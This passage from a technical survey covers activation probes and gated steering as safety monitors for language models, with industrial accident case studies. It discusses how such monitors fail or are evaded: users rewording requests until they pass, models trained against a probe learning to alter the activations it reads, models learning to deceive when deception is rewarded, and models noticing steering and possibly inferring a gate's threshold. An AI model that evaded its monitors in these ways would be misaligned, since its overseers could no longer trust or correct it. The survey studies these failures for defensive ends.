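The learned trigger did better than the fixed schedule in all five pairings on GSM8K, three of five on MATH-500, and all three on a set of common-sense questions. On MATH-500, the trigger's evidence came too late. Its detection score was only 0.57 to 0.59 after 128 tokens, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 on complete solutions. A better actuator could make up for this. With the same draft model and trigger, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the actuator turned a loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 7.

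A stronger model isn't always a better helper, however. On its own, GPT-4.1 solved slightly more GSM8K problems than GPT-4o, but it raised the draft model's accuracy to only 79.5%, while GPT-4o raised it to 91.0%. GPT-4.1's passages were nearly three times as long and turned more correct solutions into wrong ones.

Timing's share of the gain is less certain. The learned trigger usually led to more help than the fixed schedule, about twice as many tokens for Llama. Trivedi and colleagues also tried a cascade that waited for Llama to finish, then sent the problems it had probably got wrong to the stronger model. The cascade reached 87.8%, one point less than acting partway through, a difference too small to establish with a single run on a few hundred problems. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying which problems need help.

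They recommend acting partway through only when the detection score after 128 tokens is at least 0.70, and otherwise using the cascade. Their results fit this rule loosely, since the largest gain, 20 points, came from a draft model with a score of 0.69.

### When the actuator changes the monitored signal

A cooldown deals with a score that stays high after the problem has gone. It is more dangerous when the intervention lowers the score but the cause remains, because the gate then closes too soon.

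Suppose the chat assistant uses a refusal vector with a momentary gate, and the probe reads activations after the steering. A dangerous request gives a score of 0.95, so the gate opens. The steering moves the activations towards refusal, the probe's score falls to 0.5, and the gate closes. Because the request is still there, the model then resumes its dangerous answer, and the score climbs back to 0.95 and reopens the gate. The user might receive alternating fragments of refusal and instructions.

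Hysteresis with a lower threshold of 0.6 wouldn't help, because the steering pushes the score below that too. A latch would help. A probe at an earlier layer than the steering would also help, because steering at layer 15 can't change layer 7 within the same pass. The steering can still affect layer 7 in later passes through the words the model writes. If the probe scored only the latest words, it might be scoring just a polite refusal, so the monitor should score the original request as well.

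The partly open gates of DSAS have this kind of loop within a single token, since every gate after the first reads activations that earlier layers have steered. Suppose a token's raw score is 3 at the first steered layer, and full steering at one layer lowers the score at each later layer by 4. The first gate opens to 0.95, which lowers the next score to −0.8. The second gate then opens to 0.31 and the third to 0.11.

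This is desirable if the score falls because the toxic content is going away. But as the thermometer example showed, an intervention can change a reading without changing what it measures. If that happened here, the later gates would close on a token that still needs steering, and nobody would notice because each gate would be responding correctly to its score.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted these gates on unsteered activations, but in use the gates receive steered activations. Training the gates and the steering together removes this mismatch. If the mismatch did serious damage, joint training should consistently do better, but it did so only on Gemma 2. This feedback from steering to the gates therefore doesn't seem to do much harm in these models, although the two training methods differ in more than the gates' training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of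 the feedback.

### Steering with a feedback controller

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues deliberately use the effect of earlier steering on later layers. They borrow the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industry. It measures the error, which is the gap between the desired and actual states, and bases its correction on the error's current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

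Here the error at layer k, r(k), is the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted text. The steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d · (r(k) − r(k−1))

where K_p, K_i and K_d set the weight of each term. Ordinary steering with a mean difference uses only the first term. Its weakness is that the correction shrinks with the error, so if something keeps pushing the activations back, the two settle into a balance short of the target.

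For example, suppose the error is a single number that starts at 4, and each layer adds 1 to it after the correction. With K_p = 0.5 and no other terms, the error goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and approaches 2, where the correction of 1 cancels what the layer adds. With K_i = 0.1 as well, the accumulated errors add a growing amount to the correction, and the error is close to zero after six layers. It then overshoots to about −0.26 before returning towards zero. The derivative term limits overshoot by weakening the correction while the error is falling quickly.

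Nguyen and colleagues prove versions of these results for a simplified model of the layers, and observed the same pattern in a small Qwen model and in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers. In their toxicity tests, they added the two extra terms to an existing method that already computes its vectors layer by layer:

| Model | Toxic output, unsteered | Existing method | With the extra terms |
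|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

The improvements are about as large as the variation between runs, but averaging each figure over ten runs makes them more credible. On Gemma, they came with a drop in MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 51.3%, slightly below the existing method's 51.8%. As the theory predicts, a large K_i with a small K_p made the results unstable, and adding a small derivative term restored them.

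The feedback operates only while the developer computes the vectors. The errors are averaged over training prompts, and the model then receives the same vectors for every request, so a request that needs twice the usual correction still gets the usual amount. Despite the name, the intervention is always on, and feedback was used only to choose its strength. DSAS measures each token as it arrives but doesn't track earlier errors, so it corresponds roughly to the proportional term alone. A controller that combined the two would accumulate errors within each request, and would also need to guard against overshoot each time.

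### Models that detect steering

The steered model might also notice the intervention and respond to it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations. They injected vectors for concepts such as "London" about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and asked it whether it detected anything.

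Without special training, seven open models reported the injection between 0% and 8% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite a 2025 test by Lindsey in which Claude models also showed low reliability. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then fine-tuned the seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest detected 43.3%. No model reported an injection when there was none.

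In Gemma 2, the detection rate was close to zero for weak vectors and passed 90% once the strength reached 2. Detection also worked only for vectors that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors. Vectors computed by a different method, with a cosine similarity below 0.3 to the training vectors, went unnoticed at least 91% of the time. The models had learned to recognise a family of directions, so a developer who computed a refusal vector differently might escape detection.

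Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When five models were steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave the wrong answer more often than the originals. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent. Fine-tuning also cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0% and, even without steering, raised the share of harmful requests the large Qwen model complied with from 1% to 23%.

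McKenzie and colleagues found roughly the reverse, that models sometimes recovered from steering without being trained to detect it. Detection and resistance therefore appear to be separate abilities, so a developer who wants to know whether a refusal vector will keep working has to test for resistance directly.

A model's ability to detect steering would matter more with a gated vector than with an always-on one. An always-on vector is present for every request, so a model that noticed it would learn nothing about the current one. A model that noticed a gated vector would learn that the trigger had fired, and if it could connect this with its own outputs, it could learn where the threshold lies. None of these experiments tested whether any model does this.

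## Triggers and actuators under distribution shift

A developer measures a trigger's error rates on one set of inputs and one version of the model. Those rates hold in use only while the inputs and the model stay much the same, and for a popular assistant both change. Users bring new tasks, people who get refusals try other wordings, and the company releases new versions.

### Four changes and what they do to a trigger

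| Change | Example | Missed-demand rate | Spurious-trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Users start pasting in whole books | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| New share of hazardous inputs | A news story sets off a wave of dangerous requests | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| New version of the model | The company fine-tunes the model and keeps the old probe | Falls if scores rise, rises if they fall | Rises if scores rise, falls if they fall |
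| Users who adapt | People reword dangerous requests until one gets through | Rises | Hardly changes |

A probe learns to separate the examples in its training data. Its score on text unlike those examples may depend on something irrelevant, such as length or language, so the developer can't tell in advance whether false positives or false negatives will increase.

If hazards become more or less common but still resemble the old ones, the trigger's error rates stay the same, but the number of errors changes. The earlier chat assistant handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its trigger catches 95% of those and trips on 0.1% of the rest. If dangerous exchanges become ten times as common, the trigger misses 50 a day instead of 5. The share of trips caused by dangerous exchanges also rises from 9% to 49%, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the trigger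 had improved.

A new version of the model changes the numbers that the probe reads, so the same prompt can get a different score. A monitor that reads only the user's text avoids this problem.

Some distribution shift comes from users adapting to evade the trigger. They keep whatever wording scores below the threshold, so misses accumulate even if the average score hardly changes. When ordinary users take up a new task, by contrast, their scores may rise or fall.

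### Why a silent trigger is hard to notice

If the spurious-trip rate rose from 0.1% to 1.5%, the assistant would refuse about 15,000 harmless exchanges a day instead of 1,000, and the company would soon get complaints. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, daily trips would drop only from about 1,095 to 1,050. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size by about 33 in either direction, and changes in traffic move it further. The users behind the 50 missed exchanges would get what they asked for and have no reason to complain.

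A shift that lowers every score is easier to spot because false alarms also fall, so the trigger fires much less often. But staff who had been trying to reduce false alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

The fall in sensitivity also affects whether the company should use a gate at all. With a refusal vector that works 90% of the time, the gate was better than always-on steering as long as a missed hazard was less than about 222,000 times as bad as a needless intervention. At 50% sensitivity, that limit becomes

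(0.9999 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 22,000

A company that put the ratio at 100,000 would have been right to use the gate before the shift but not after it. The lower limit, below which never intervening is better, rises only from about 12 to 22.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

The most detailed public account of probes under distribution shift is a Google DeepMind study from January 2026. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because attackers' questions resemble network defenders' questions, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

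The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. The test sets included conversations with several turns, disguised requests, and very long prompts consisting mostly of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts of that length was difficult because their activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. Working around this limit made training cost 22 times as much.

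A probe trained on short prompts therefore has to work on long ones, and its accuracy depends heavily on how it combines token scores. Suppose each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 6 and every other token scores −3. The average score is 1.5 in a 100-token prompt but −2.9995 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −3 it would be without the passage. In the tests, a linear probe that averaged scores over the prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

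An attention probe weights the tokens instead of counting them equally. It computes a score v and a relevance q for each token j, then takes a weighted average, with weights from the softmax function:

prompt score = Σⱼ exp(qⱼ) · vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

Attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If q is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The 50 harmful tokens then have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens, but less than 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

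Attention could also cause false alarms on long inputs. Among a million harmless tokens, one may have a relevance high enough to dominate the average, and the probe fires if that token also has a high score. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax attention over-fires on long contexts, but in their results table, the standard attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks.

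Taking a maximum prevents dilution because the highest score in a passage stays the same however much harmless text surrounds it. The team's MultiMax design learns several ways of scoring tokens, takes the maximum under each, and adds the maxima together. A probe trained with softmax but used with maxima missed none of the long attacks.

The probe also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, since each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

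The team chose a compromise. It slides a 10-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average in each window, and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a stray token, while a harmful passage of 50 tokens still fills several windows.

The table gives the percentage of errors on each test set. These errors are false alarms in the first four rows and misses in the next five. The last column gives the results for a language model that reads and classifies the prompt.

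| Test set | Average | Softmax attention | Maxima | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
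| Long attacks | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks with known disguises | 70.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks with new disguises | 47.6 | 43.4 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted error | 6.2 | 3.5 | 21.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Because attacks are rare, the weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The team used the same weights to choose each probe's threshold, which partly explains why even the good probes miss so many attacks.

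No method was best on every test set. The selected probe solved most of the problem with long prompts but still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. More varied training data could replace the better design, though this approach has drawbacks. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, and had a weighted error of 2.4%.

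Maxima seem to help with the shift to long prompts rather than with classification in general. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, softmax attention did slightly better than maxima. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs the team took from that search use something like MultiMax, although the search started from an attention probe. One had a weighted error of 2.5%, too close to the selected probe's to say which is better.

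### Deferring the uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage reads everything the first flags.

To choose the thresholds, the developer starts from a system that sends every validation prompt to the language model. The developer then reassigns prompts to the probe in steps, working inward from either end of the score range. Each step saves calls to the language model and changes the number of errors. The two ends don't affect each other, so the developer can always take the step that adds the fewest errors per call saved. Some steps reduce the number of errors, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

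At the best setting, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about 2% of the cost. The paper gives the share of deferred prompts as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The 3% figure fits the cost better, because deferring 8% of average-length prompts would cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on all of them. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

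A cascade of this kind helps with a new input only if the probe gives it an uncertain score. In the averaging example, the long prompt with a harmful passage scored −2.9995, which looks like a confident "harmless", so the cascade would never send it to the language model.

Users who adapt remain the hardest case. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known disguises, but 42.5% of attacks newly disguised by another language model. Flash missed 20.7% of the newly disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They present probes as a supplement to other defences, including ones that act on users instead of single prompts.

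### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four tasks, including recognising harmful requests and personal data, on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the probes. A fall of at least 0.05 in the detection score counted as a "big drop".

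Quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, caused a big drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, and the score ended below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Probes for personal data were affected most and probes related to refusal least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of 8 to 10 points after fine-tuning a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

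The information is usually still in the activations after the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The direction that separates the two classes had moved, so the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

The detection score can also miss serious damage, because it measures only whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags only 0.04% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones. The detection score stays at 0.98 because the order of the prompts hasn't changed.

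In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) moved a probe from one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model to the next. The share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but its detection score fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. On another Mistral update, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, and the detection score again hardly changed.

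The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases compared, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Duan's criteria would have flagged none of them.

Most of the damage was therefore extra false alarms, but nine of the ten cases in which false alarms doubled began from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. A company with a working assistant is more likely to replace one chat model with another. Of the eight such updates, one doubled the false alarms, one was the silent Mistral failure, and six did less harm. The test data and prompt formats also varied, so this comparison is only rough.

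### Shift in the actuator

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods meant to stop models from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They checked whether steering preserved the models' general abilities, their safety on plainly harmful requests, and their safety on disguised harmful requests. The table shows percentages before and after steering with the mean-difference vector, which they fitted with examples of proper refusals to protect safety.

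| Model | Alarming but harmless questions answered | Safe responses to plainly harmful requests | Safe responses to disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The usual tests, which use only plain requests, would have found little wrong with most of these models and missed the side effect that the disguised requests exposed. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of disguised requests lie close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless questions also makes it more willing to answer disguised requests.

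The intended effect can also fail to transfer. One of the five methods learned its vector directly from example answers. It raised the larger Llama's answer rate by 4 percentage points on questions like those in training, but lowered it by 21 points on a harder set from another source.

These vectors push the model towards answering, so the results don't show that a refusal vector would fail in the same way. In the AlphaSteer tests, an always-on refusal vector made a Qwen model refuse every disguised request, while gated versions let some through. For refusal, the trigger may well be more fragile than the actuator. Disguised requests are a bigger problem for a gated system that relaxes refusals, because the trigger classifies them as harmless and opens the gate, and the actuator then makes the model more likely to comply.

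A model update could also make a steering vector less effective, since the developer computed it from the old model's activations. Duan's evidence that directions move makes this plausible, although neither update study tested frozen steering vectors. The update would not affect a ready-made refusal.

### What nobody sees after an intervention

To track a distribution shift, the developer needs fresh examples with correct labels, but interventions remove some of the most useful ones, a problem statisticians call censoring. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, once the assistant has stopped a reply, nobody sees how the exchange would have ended.

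Both simple ways of handling the stopped exchanges distort the retraining data. In the chat example, the trigger stops 95 dangerous exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. If the developer labels every stopped exchange as dangerous, over 90% of those labels are false, and retraining on them reinforces the probe's mistakes. If the developer drops the stopped exchanges, only 5 of the 100 dangerous ones remain. Dangerous exchanges then appear a twentieth as common as they are, and the remaining examples are the ones the probe scored lowest.

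The outcomes of exchanges that went through can be observed in principle, but only if someone checks them. A log that treats every exchange without a trip as harmless will record the harmful ones the monitor missed as correctly allowed.

The actuator affects how much can be learned about what would have happened without the intervention. If the assistant's software withholds a reply, it can still let the model finish the draft and save it for a reviewer. If it blocks a tool call, it can't run the call to check whether files would have been lost. A shadow deployment, which logs when the monitor would have triggered but never intervenes, avoids this censoring but doesn't protect anyone.

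### Training a model against its monitor

A developer might want to train on the monitor's score, penalising the model whenever the probe fires. But the model can lower the score either by stopping the behaviour or by keeping it and changing the activations that the probe reads.

Suppose training gives a dangerous answer 1 point for being helpful, minus the probe's score, and gives a refusal 0.5 points. A dangerous answer that the probe detects might score 0.95 and earn only 0.05 points, less than a refusal. One that the probe misses might score 0.05 and earn 0.95 points, so if the model ever produces one by chance, training will reinforce it. The pendulum controllers that learned from penalties couldn't avoid them this way, because the penalty depended on the simulated pole's real movement, not on a learned estimate of it.

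Shire and Kim cite experiments in which fine-tuned models learned to alter the monitored part of their activations, and fitting new monitors didn't solve the problem. They also cite evidence that monitors that score single tokens were highly vulnerable under reinforcement learning, while probes that use a maximum or attention held up.

A signal can also fail when nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2026 report by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a probe failed after reinforcement learning, even though the training never used the probe's score. It also cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that models can learn to deceive in real training runs when deception earns a reward.

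The same paper suggests why truth probes in particular may fail. Developers often fit them on examples in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is always the expected answer in these examples, so the probe may have learned to recognise either. Once training rewards a false answer, the expected answer is no longer the true one, and a probe that detects the expected answer will mark the false answer as true.

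A cautious developer would keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checks. Its signal could still become unreliable, but training wouldn't directly reward the model for evading that monitor.

### Re-setting the threshold and refitting the probe

The easiest repair after an update is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine cases, and in each the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target on average. The repair needs no new labels, but it may not restore sensitivity. In the Mistral case with 15% false alarms, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the repair.

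A target of 0.1% would need about 3,000 prompts, as calculated earlier. Gao recommends having monitors abstain when the data can't support a threshold, and instead escalating cases and limiting an agent's permissions.

Stored prompts also go out of date as users change. Live traffic is fresher, but it contains an unknown number of harmful prompts. Suppose the developer sets the threshold to flag the 140 highest-scoring prompts in every 10,000. If 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, the trigger might catch 40 of them. If 500 are harmful, it still flags only 140 prompts, so it can't catch more than 28% of the harmful ones. In Shire and Kim's experiments, probes repaired this way caught 21% to 32% of harmful prompts when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, and only 4% to 7% when they rose to 25%.

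The developer can check whether an update requires a repair by counting how many stored harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. Across probes at many layers, this count flagged 94% of the damaging changes and correctly passed 89% of the others. A check based on the detection score flagged only 2% of the damaging changes. To measure sensitivity as well, the developer must also store and run labelled harmful prompts.

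If the probe's ranking has worsened, a new threshold isn't enough. The developer can refit the probe on labelled examples or use a method Duan tested that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 damaged cases, this recovered at least half of the lost detection score or raised the score above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that one version of the method left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried, so the developer still needs to reset the threshold afterwards.

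A probe can also be designed to be less sensitive to updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests "anchored" probes, which describe an input by how it relates to a fixed set of reference inputs. If an update moves all the activations in a similar way, those relations change less than the raw activations do. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average loss was between 0.1 and 1.2 points.

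### A second trigger for unfamiliar inputs

Re-setting and refitting happen after the developer knows about a change. A second trigger could react to a single input on which the probe is unreliable. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a similar mechanism for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Each learned component would come with a statement of the conditions it needs, and would report "unknown" or a degraded status when those conditions don't hold. The paper is a research agenda and includes no measurements of how well this works.

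For a probe trained on short prompts, the condition could be a simple length limit. A rule that sent every prompt over 10,000 tokens to a language model would have caught the long attacks that the averaging probe confidently missed. A more general rule would escalate prompts whose activations are far from those in the training data.

Unfamiliar inputs are mostly harmless, however, so this trigger needs a mild actuator, such as a slower monitor or a fallback model. Evidence from model updates suggests that a general test for change would often fire unnecessarily. When Shire and Kim used a standard statistical test to check whether the probe's scores had changed at all, it caught 97% of the damaging changes but also raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless ones.

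The second trigger also does little to catch users who adapt. A successful disguise makes a dangerous request look familiar, as Goyal and Daumé saw in the activations, so a distance measure would not flag it.

### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of exchanges, whatever their scores, is the most direct way to discover that a trigger no longer fires when it should. An audit doesn't require the company to let more harmful exchanges through, because those below the threshold go out anyway and a reviewer can judge the stopped ones from the saved drafts. For a minor harm such as rude language, the company could also withhold the intervention in a few random cases and observe the results, but it couldn't justify that for help with a chemical weapon.

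A simple audit is slow when hazards are rare. If the company reviewed 1% of its million daily exchanges, reviewers would read 10,000 a day, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. They would find a missed hazard about once every 20 days at 95% sensitivity and once every two days at 50%, so they would need some weeks to tell the two rates apart.

Sampling some exchanges more heavily gives faster results. Suppose 5,000 exchanges a day score just under the threshold, between 0.5 and 0.9, and 30 of the 50 missed hazards are among them. Reviewing a random tenth of this group takes 25 hours and finds about three hazards. Each represents ten, so the estimate for the group is about 30. Another 25 hours would cover about one in 2,000 of the remaining exchanges, where each hazard found represents 2,000.

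The second group contains the other 20 missed hazards, and at that rate a reviewer would find one about every 100 days. An audit with a realistic budget quickly detects when a trigger has begun to score hazards just below its threshold, but it may take months to detect when a trigger scores them far below. A language model could read a much larger sample, though it may miss some of the same hazards as the probe.

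Audits also require people to read private conversations, most of them innocent. Gao recommends restricting access to monitoring logs and keeping as few of them as possible, which leaves the developer with fewer past cases to learn from when the distribution shifts again.

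## Failure modes and how safety engineering handles them

A gated intervention can fail even when its monitor scores every input correctly. An update can disconnect the gate, or a technician can switch the protection off for a test and forget to switch it back on. The process industries have decades of practice dealing with such faults, including valves that rust in place, and they learned much of what they know from accidents.

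### Safety instrumented systems

Process engineers call a gated protection system, such as the flare system described at the start, a safety instrumented system. Its parts are the sensor, the logic solver and the final element, usually a valve. The gate is the logic solver's output, often an electric current that holds the valve in its normal position.

IEC 61511 calls for a plant's safety system to be separate enough from its ordinary control system that a fault in the latter can't compromise it. Suppose one gauge both controls the filling of a tank and triggers the safety shut-off. If the gauge sticks at 60%, the control system keeps filling the tank, and the shut-off never acts because it reads the same 60%. A single fault both creates the hazard and disables the protection. If the shut-off had its own gauge, an overflow would take two faults.

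### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had separate protection of this kind, but it failed. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, explains why. A gauge on Tank 912 showed the fuel level in the control room and could set off three alarms at successive heights. Above those heights, an independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically.

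At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into the tank. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm levels, so the supervisors, who relied on the alarms to control filling, had no warning. The switch didn't respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and its vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Just after 6:01, the cloud exploded, probably ignited by a spark from a firewater pump. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

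The switch's test lever had three positions. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lowered position was useful only on tanks where the switch detected low levels. On Tank 912, it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the installers apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering and never fitted it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay down or fall after a test, so a test meant to find hidden faults could leave the switch disabled without anyone noticing.

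The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but they didn't record the faults consistently, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened.

At that rate, the gauge would stick about 50 times a year. If one in ten of those faults required the switch to act, a switch that failed 1% of the times it was needed would still allow an overflow about every 20 years. Protection that looks reliable each time it is needed may not be enough if ordinary control keeps failing. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* quotes a post-accident task group's advice to determine how reliable a protective system needs to be before installing it.

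### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The protection at Buncefield failed to act, whereas in the two 737 MAX crashes an automatic system acted when it shouldn't have. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of its predecessor, which made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

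According to the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), the MCAS trigger relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots used their electric trim switches to correct its last movement. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position, so repeated commands could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

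The first crash was Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of them. A message should have warned the pilots that the sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. The pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

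The captain kept the aircraft under control for a time by correcting each nose-down movement. After he handed over the controls, the first officer's corrections were too small. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending. All 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157.

The sensor on the second aircraft seems to have failed for a different reason. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and it criticised the Ethiopian investigators for leaving its evidence out of their final report. If the NTSB is right, better calibration would not have prevented the second crash. The underlying weakness was that one wrong reading, whatever its cause, could repeatedly trigger a powerful action.

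### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. People often summarise the cause as disabled emergency braking, but the car had two braking systems, and each failed to help for a different reason. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline for Uber's own system:

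| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
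| 0.02 | The human operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but no sound alerted her when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

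The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the system would probably have done worse on the road.

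The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone.

All three designs relied on people to make up for weaknesses in the automation. The supervisors at Buncefield had to notice a display that had stopped moving, and the pilots had to work out which of several warnings mattered. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew completed an emergency procedure. An AI company that relies on a human reviewer should ask whether that person will have enough time and information to act.

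### Failure modes and defences

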